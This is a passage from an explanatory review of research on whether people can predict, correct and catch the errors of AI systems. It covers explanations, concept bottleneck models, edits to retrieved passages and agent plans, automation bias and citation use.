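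Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to work out the model's answer on whether students are guaranteed lunch. But another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from it that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The volunteer then changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

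The volunteers did worst on follow-up questions that changed an assumption in the original question. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than flipping a coin. The explanations often didn't address the changed assumption.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Scoring may account for part of the difference from the human result, because the models could skip a prediction when they had too little information, whereas people always had to guess. But a model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips, so explanations may not help people as much as they helped Mayne and colleagues' predictors.

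Retrieved passages might help people predict a model more than explanations do, because models usually follow the passages. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, guessing that Qwen2.5-7B would repeat the altered dates and numbers would have been right for 92% of the claims that the test could trace.

But that person would have been wrong about every claim the model made from memory. Reviewers most need a warning about those claims, and the model's citations don't identify them. Researchers could test a retrieval display directly by showing people the passages with and without citations, changing one passage, and asking them to predict the model's new answer.

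### Better at predicting, worse at correcting

Someone who can predict a model should be better able to notice when it is about to go wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. As with MYCIN, the steps shown were the ones the program had computed.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's price. Others also saw the formula that produced it, which in the simpler version was

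price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After a training phase with ten apartments, they guessed what price the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw the model's prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. A comparison group estimated the sale prices without a model.

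Seeing the model's formula helped people only when it was short enough to use. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the price the model would give, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Seeing the simple formula did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better on average by accepting its price.

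The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. For the same apartment with one bathroom, it gives $816,000. The model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom home hardly needs, because it doesn't compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms.

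People who saw a formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the price. Both groups gave higher estimates than people who had no model. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and the simple formula overpriced it by $541,000. People with a model also estimated its price less accurately than people without one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, and found the same pattern. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their own. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the unusual apartments than those who didn't.

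There were two likely explanations. The formula might have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, which they were more likely to notice if they priced the apartment themselves first. Or people who could predict the model well might have been influenced by their own prediction. In the first two experiments, they predicted that the model would give the three-bathroom apartment a high price just before they made their own estimate.

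The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants predicted the model's price. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model's prices for unusual apartments less, so writing down a prediction can't have been the whole cause. Some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They made better estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This supports the idea that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself.

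The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with a short formula, and experts reading a search assistant's sources might behave differently. But the experiments distinguish predicting the model's price from correcting it. A person can predict the price just by applying the formula, but correcting it requires noticing something the formula leaves out, and the display didn't highlight that.

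The formula did help the researchers, who used it to find the unusual apartments. They saw that it would put far too high a price on extra bathrooms. They were looking for cases where the model would fail and had time to think about them, as a designer does when testing a system before release. Their participants were pricing one apartment after another, and a message about the rooms helped them instead.

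## Can people correct the system by changing its context?

Someone who spots a wrong answer can ignore it and write their own, but that doesn't change the system. Correcting the system itself means editing something it works from, such as a passage or a plan.

### What an edit can reach

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days because it retrieved last year's policy. The limit is now 30 days. An employee can fix that one answer by deleting the old policy from the prompt and running the model again. Replacing the document in the collection also fixes later answers, as long as the search finds the new version. But if the assistant generally gives old documents as much weight as new ones, it will make the same mistake with the delivery policy. Fixing that means changing how the system treats its sources, through new instructions, a different ranking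 of search results or retraining.

| What the person edits | What changes if the edit works | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in one prompt | This answer | The document collection, and so probably the next answer |
| A document in the collection | Later answers that draw on it | Other copies, and whatever the model learned in training |
| A stored memory | Later sessions in which the harness supplies it | How much weight the model gives to memories |
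| A plan | The rest of this run | How the agent will plan the next similar task |
| A named concept inside the model | This prediction | The part of the model that got the concept wrong |

TEIRESIAS let an expert add a rule that applied to every later case, but a language model has no readable rule about old documents that the employee could rewrite.

### Overriding a concept

The clearest test of correction comes from concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that have to describe an input in terms people have chosen before they make a prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. It works in two stages:

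ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the x-ray, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and ŷ is the predicted severity. The second stage, f, uses only the concepts as input. If the model has wrongly labeled a flaw in the image as a bone spur, a radiologist can override that value and run f again to get a new grade.

The model used ten concepts and a severity scale from 0 to 3. Depending on how the researchers trained it, its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44, no worse than an ordinary network's 0.44. Software then replaced the predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

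Corrections also helped a second model distinguish 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this result is optimistic, because they assigned the same attributes to every bird of a species. The "true" values used for corrections therefore depended partly on the species the model was supposed to identify.

Whether corrections work depends on training. The two stages can learn separately, with f learning from the true concepts, or they can learn together by minimising

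error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

When λ is small, the network can predict grades more accurately by letting a concept's value stop matching its name. With λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. A radiologist would have no warning, because the concept would still be labeled "bone spur". Training the stages separately gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse results when nobody corrected anything.

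### Information that leaks past the names

Researchers call the underlying problem leakage, meaning that the concept values carry information their names don't cover. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, say "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". For a 7, the answer to both is no, which shouldn't help the model decide. But the first stage passes on scores instead of yes or no answers, and a 7 may get slightly different scores from an 8. The second stage can learn to use those differences. If a person then corrects both scores to exactly zero, they also erase the information the model was using.

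One way to measure leakage, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

Designers often allow leakage deliberately, because a short list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant in an image. Some add an extra, unnamed channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that people can still correct such models if edits don't destroy the extra information and information about each concept stays in its own place. Several leaky designs respond to corrections at least about as well as models with very little leakage.

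Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such conditions are not enough. The second stage may have learned to use a concept together with the unnamed channel, including the first stage's usual mistakes. If someone corrects only the concept, the second stage receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

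They also tested how often this happens, using bird photographs and 80 different sets of 50 concepts. Software corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. An existing training method rewards the model for being right once every concept is correct, and the method achieved this. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) was at some point higher than with no corrections. Someone who fixes only three of the 50 concepts could stop at such a point.

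Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every correction that raised the loss. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Even before the penalty, the increases were small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst point in each set. That is about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to models trained without either method. Partial corrections therefore seem unlikely to do much damage here on average, but a user can't tell which ones will raise the loss.

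Another approach is to limit how much information the concepts can carry. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose with each additional group of concepts that the software corrected.

### When people make the edits

In all these experiments, software made the corrections from an answer key. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested people instead. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. Some participants saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and a third group could also switch the concepts on or off and watch the answer update.

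People were more likely to edit a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even with only six concepts to check, people did not change at least two thirds of the model's mistakes. About a third of the people who could edit never did.

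Having the option to edit didn't make people significantly more accurate than seeing only the model's answer (83% against 79% for birds, 83% against 81% for emails). In the bird study, participants who edited reached 86% accuracy, a significant improvement. These participants may have been more motivated, although leaving out people who never edited made no difference in the email study.

Experts have had similar difficulties. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise a model for diagnosing skin conditions. Seven of them made 93 edits, and 14 of those changed the model's diagnosis. When members of the public played Blackjack with a model's advice, 29 of their 243 edits changed that advice. Many of these edits were experiments with a slider, so they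 weren't all failed corrections. Still, the study found that people agreed with the model more often without becoming significantly more accurate.

### Editing what a language model reads

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which has to make its prediction from the concepts, a language model can answer without relying on a particular passage, because it can also draw on the rest of the prompt and on its training. Even so, editing passages often changes the answer as intended. When Abbas and colleagues changed a date or number everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edit for 391 of the 426 claims that gave a result.

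But if an employee corrects only one page of the refund policy, the old limit may remain in a list of frequently asked questions, and the model could still use it.

A text description can also serve as a bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a system classifies an image using only a caption. The researchers took the 20 classes it most often got wrong and added one concept typical of the right class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points across the datasets. For flowers it rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, so the model still got over a quarter wrong with a hint from someone who knew the answer.

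Stored memories are less dependable. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save experience from earlier tasks and reuse it. This experience is either raw (step-by-step records of successful tasks) or condensed into general lessons. The researchers emptied, scrambled or replaced each type and measured whether the agents' success rates changed, using four agent systems and 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

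Damaging the raw records usually made the agents much less successful, but damaging the condensed lessons mostly made little difference, even in a system that stored nothing else. Removing the lessons from that system lowered its success rate, but replacing them with strings of symbols such as "%$#&" hardly did. The agents seem to have benefited more from having some text there than from its content.

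People who want to correct an agent are more likely to read and edit a short lesson than a long record of clicks, but the agent might behave as before even after they rewrite the lesson.

The experiment is a limited test of correction. Ignoring an irrelevant lesson is sensible, and an agent can change its behaviour without changing its success rate. Zhao and colleagues also found that many of the lessons were too vague to guide a decision. A specific fact, such as a user's allergy, might have more effect.

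People can also edit the model's written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test in which software replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and the agent continues from there. The agent writes all the later steps again, so it may notice the contradiction and return to its original conclusion. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the step had no influence or that the agent reversed the edit, and someone trying to correct the agent couldn't tell which from the answer alone.

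### Would better evidence fix the answer?

Editing a passage helps only if the model's error came from its evidence. Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested this in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, using five collections of documents in which people had already marked the relevant sentences. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now well out of date, quoted their evidence and then answered. The researchers measured the overlap between these quotes and the human-marked sentences with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. They also asked the models the same questions with the human-marked sentences supplied as evidence.

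The last two columns of the table combine their counts to show how many of each model's errors disappeared when it received that evidence.

| Task | GPT-4's overlap when right | GPT-4's overlap when wrong | GPT-4 errors fixed | Gemini errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 70% | 69% |
| Spotting personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 34% | 51% |
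| Comparing treatments (Evidence Inference) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 42% | 55% |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 34% | 30% |
| Checking health claims (HealthFC) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 85% | 56% |

Errors in evidence and errors in answers often occur together, but how strongly they are linked depends on the task. In the first two rows, part of the link probably comes from the data itself. A harmless comment contains no evidence of an attack, so a model that wrongly calls it an attack and quotes a sentence gets both the answer and the evidence wrong.

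Supplying the right evidence fixed between 30% and 85% of the errors. The remaining errors need a different correction, because the model still got the answer wrong with the relevant sentences in its context. The true benefit may also be smaller than these figures, because both models ran with some randomness and a few errors would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

In 65% of the cases where GPT-4 overlooked the sentences marked as evidence in HealthFC, it could answer correctly whether those sentences were supplied or deleted. Elbakian and Carton infer that other sentences supported the same answer. This redundancy makes the model more reliable, but it also means that deleting one faulty sentence may not change the answer if others repeat the mistake.

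### Editing an agent's plan

A plan seems easiest to correct because it is short and the agent hasn't acted on it yet. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

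Participants were in four groups. One group watched the agent plan and act by itself, one could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, and one could do both. The table shows how often the agent got the right result.

| Task | Automatic | Edit plan | Control actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
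| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this. A tutorial had explained the rule and the interface had a button for splitting steps, yet only about one person in eight ended up with the right result. Controlling only the actions couldn't help, because participants couldn't add a missing action once the agent had started.

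The plan for the alarms was already correct, and people's edits made it worse. The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this, but people who controlled the agent's actions sometimes did.

Being able to edit plans didn't make people more suspicious of bad ones. Only 3–21% of those who couldn't edit distrusted the flawed plans, and those who could edit were hardly better at judging them. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers, He and colleagues, suggest that a clear, logical layout made flawed plans look trustworthy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users have to find and define a problem before they can correct it.

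The agent also carried out about a third of the high-quality plans incorrectly (235 of 717), usually because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents follow plans much more reliably, so these failure rates are out of date. People's tendency to accept a plausible plan is less likely to have changed, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

### When does an edit count as control?

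Editing a system's context gives a person control when the output reflects the edit, the person can predict how the output will change, and the edit doesn't change anything they wanted to keep.

The output has to follow bad edits as well as good ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared concept bottleneck models and found that those with fewer ways to bypass the named concepts gained more from correct edits and lost more from incorrect ones. A more controllable system therefore does more damage when the person is wrong, as with the alarms. It may still be better to oversee, because the person can see the effect of a mistaken edit and undo it, provided the agent hasn't already acted on it.

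The x-ray model with λ at 0.01 did not respond predictably to correction. When software corrected its concepts, its grades changed, but on average they moved slightly further from the truth. An agent that does equally well with a lesson or a row of symbols fails at an earlier step, because its behaviour hardly depends on the lesson's content.

Unwanted changes are easy to miss when researchers report only average accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), software strengthened the concepts labelled as present in each bird photograph, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 61% of the errors but also made 9.9% of the correct answers wrong. Most answers were correct to begin with, so for every 100 photographs, the edits corrected about 14 answers and made about 8 wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the same method corrected 41% of the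 errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong.

The employee who replaces the refund policy can check for all this without knowing anything about the model's internals. They can repeat the original question, rephrase it, and then ask about something the new document doesn't change, such as delivery times.

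## Do people catch more errors when they can see sources and explanations?

If an AI assistant answers from an outdated refund policy, nobody will replace the policy until someone notices that the answer is wrong. Psychologists studied how people notice machine errors long before language models existed, often in simulated cockpits where the instrument panel already showed the information needed to catch the error.

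### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the setup in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Over eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

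The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses an unannounced event, and an error of commission when a person follows a wrong instruction.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six. The correct information was on the same screen throughout. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, though the participants were undergraduates, not pilots.

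The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those who didn't, because its many correct prompts outweighed the new mistakes. Someone who saw only these totals would have concluded that the aid simply improved performance.

The students relied on the aid despite underestimating it, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

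Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute such lapses to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the shift looks sensible and they check even less. Even someone who looks at the right gauge may not notice that it contradicts the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey found these lapses in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice and instructions don't prevent them.

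Skitka tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Students who were told in training that they *must* verify instructions still followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones on average, not clearly fewer than the 3.84 after ordinary training. Teaching students about the two kinds of error lowered this to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These results are discouraging for citation markers, which are also constant reminders to verify.

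In a third study, 70 students read about an emergency in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They also read how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the scenario, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka infers that students in the simulator had followed the computer without looking at the gauges, rather than looking at them and then choosing the computer.

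If that is right, a display that shows people contrary evidence should help a lot. But the students in the engine study were told explicitly about the conflict, while someone reading a cited answer has to find it by opening a source and comparing it with what the model wrote.

### Explanations make advice easier to accept

Explanations usually give people reasons to accept a recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the danger that Ye and Johnson's study of auditors could not rule out.

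Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, on people working with AI in general. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain when creating content. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better than the people, but when the people were better, the team usually did better than either alone.

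This average compares teams with the better partner working alone, not displays with and without an explanation, so it does not measure the effect of explanations. It does suggest that the strictest standard for oversight, that person and system together outperform either alone, is hard to meet.

### Retrieved passages against a written explanation

A language model can give the reader a fluent argument, the passages behind it, or both. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people recruited online to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims, half of them false, came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that might fool one another, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" (true).

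Sixteen people saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT based on those passages, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages together with an explanation that cited them. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict and when it gave the wrong one.

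| What people saw with the claim | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation with citations | 87% | 43% |

People judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages, up from 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Some wrote that they had found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

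People who saw only passages couldn't rely too much on ChatGPT's verdict because they never saw it. Their 54% shows how well people judge for themselves from evidence rather than how well they check an answer. The group that saw passages and a cited explanation had the setup closest to a search assistant. They caught 43% of ChatGPT's errors, against 35% for people who saw the explanation alone, but the difference could easily be chance because each group had only 16 people and each person saw about four or five wrong explanations.

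The passages did change how people caught errors. People who had only the explanation often relied on noticing that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of the times they correctly judged it wrong. For example, it rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation confirmed both details. Among people who also had the passages, 64% of these correct judgements came from reading them and 16% from spotting a contradiction. If a model contradicts itself less often, readers who see only its explanations will have fewer clues to its errors.

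Showing people arguments for both sides removed much of their overreliance, but they then did worse when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right (73% against 87%). For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins, ChatGPT repeated that rank in its argument in favour and gave his real rank, fifth, in its argument against. A reader with only these two arguments can't tell which rank ChatGPT made up.

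For about one claim in five, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence a person needed to check it. ChatGPT was right on 68% of those claims and 80% of the rest. People also did worse on those claims, whichever display they saw. The reviewers had the same incomplete evidence as the model, so they were least able to help on the claims where it was wrong more often.

How the displays compare on total accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If that fraction is *p*, people with explanations score higher than people with passages when

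0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which means p > 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. Today's models are right much more often than GPT-3.5 was. If people still behaved the same way, explanations would win more clearly on the total, and readers would still accept about two thirds of the remaining errors.

### Links beneath the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They had 308 American adults each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of the questions, but participants didn't know this. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

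| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The second column is low throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people would have guessed. Comparing the rows shows that explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, as a means of oversight should.

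The benefit of links was modest, though. With links and no explanation, people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. With both links and an explanation, which most search assistants provide, they caught 23.1% of the errors, hardly more than the 21.8% they caught with the answer alone. Adding links to an explanation still looks worthwhile, since people caught only 17.2% of the errors when they had an explanation without links.

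The links were also better than many that AI systems give in practice. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, a search assistant, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. They warn that broken or useless links presumably wouldn't help, and could do harm by making an answer look trustworthy.

People were more confident in their final answers with any of these additions, even when Theta was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, their confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.92 with the bare answer, 5.43 with links, and 5.61 with links and an explanation. After a wrong bare answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 26% after a wrong answer with both links and an explanation.

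Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On Brazil, Theta answered yes and then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. When the explanation contradicted itself, people were right 30% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 70%. When it didn't, they were right 17% of the time. With only three such explanations, something else about those questions may have caused part of the difference.

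### Who opens the sources?

Links to sources usually expose an error only if someone opens them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. Participants opened sources for about a quarter of the answers that included them.

Participants opened sources no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right (27.9% and 28.2% when there was no explanation). Certain people seem to have opened sources out of habit rather than because an answer looked suspicious. A company that counts clicks on citations would therefore learn little about whether its users notice errors.

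When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. The researchers didn't assign people to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even among people who opened a relevant source, 63% gave the wrong answer. They may have opened only one of the three, skimmed it, or missed the sentence that mattered.

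People may check more when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues first observed 16 people thinking aloud while using ChatGPT, and these participants checked sources far more often. One question asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer but then found the mistake by checking the sources. Across the sessions, participants checked sources in 30 cases and ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in four of them.

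Some of these participants took a citation as evidence of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. One, who knew a lot about language models, thought it implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". The planting experiments cast doubt on that causal claim, so readers who interpret citations this way may be trusting an answer because of a connection that doesn't exist.

Citations can also raise trust without supporting the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though they may have checked because they already distrusted the answer. The study measured reported trust rather than how many errors people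 caught, but it suggests that unopened citations mainly make an answer look more trustworthy.

### Twenty minutes of research

People may miss errors because they hurry. Recchia and colleagues gave participants much more time and told them the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three quarters of them correctly, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 75%.

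In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online chatted with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75%. They also stated how likely they thought each answer was, and the odds they gave to the model's original answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but on average they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

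Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, this made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Here it didn't clearly reduce accuracy when the model was right, but it didn't detectably improve overall accuracy either.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model had originally got it wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, combined useful information from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time.

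The second study was closer to serious review. It used 106 freelancers, each paid at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools. Half also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts judged that every list for a wrong answer included at least one question likely to point towards the truth.

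Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Both groups would have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4. People may have caught some errors but wrongly rejected at least as many correct answers. Doing research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues connect this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who starts with an answer may search for pages that support it, and a lay reader of a legal text can probably find some that seem to.

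In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking with a language model could outperform both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves almost no checking of the model's reasoning.

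### Experts doing their own work

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid strangers answering questions they had no reason to care about. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this may explain much of the automation bias researchers find. They compared nine studies that found it with four that didn't.

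All four studies without automation bias had experts doing tasks from their own work. Among the studies that found it, five had used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had used experts on unfamiliar tasks, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three had tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of automation bias was much weaker. (These groups add up to ten studies, so the review's count is slightly off.)

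The percentages from Si and Kim may not apply to a hospital or a law firm. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers have little incentive to review advice properly and do just enough to finish. Experts working in their own field care about the result, but they also know the subject and often have facts about the case that the system lacks. The review also notes that most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. Because the 13 studies differ in several ways at once, nobody can separate these causes.

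In Recchia and colleagues' second study, lack of knowledge seems a better explanation than lack of effort for why non-specialists couldn't correct an answer about surgery or evidence law. After the first 67 people had finished, the researchers began paying $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions. Accuracy in the two groups was 72% and 74% before the bonus, and 75% and 74% with it. If lack of effort had been the main problem, the bonus should have made more of a difference. The later participants were different people with slightly different instructions, so this isn't a clean test, and a bonus isn't the same as responsibility for a patient.

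Knowledge helps people catch errors, but wrong suggestions can still mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, those figures were 82% and 46%.

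### What seems to decide the outcome

Together, the experiments suggest that catching errors depends on being able to compare the output with something the model didn't supply, such as a gauge, a passage or the reviewer's own knowledge. An explanation from the model doesn't provide an independent check, although it may reveal an error if it contradicts itself. In both Si's and Kim's experiments, people caught the fewest errors when they had only an explanation. Sources provide a check only for readers who open them and know enough to recognise a conflict with the output.

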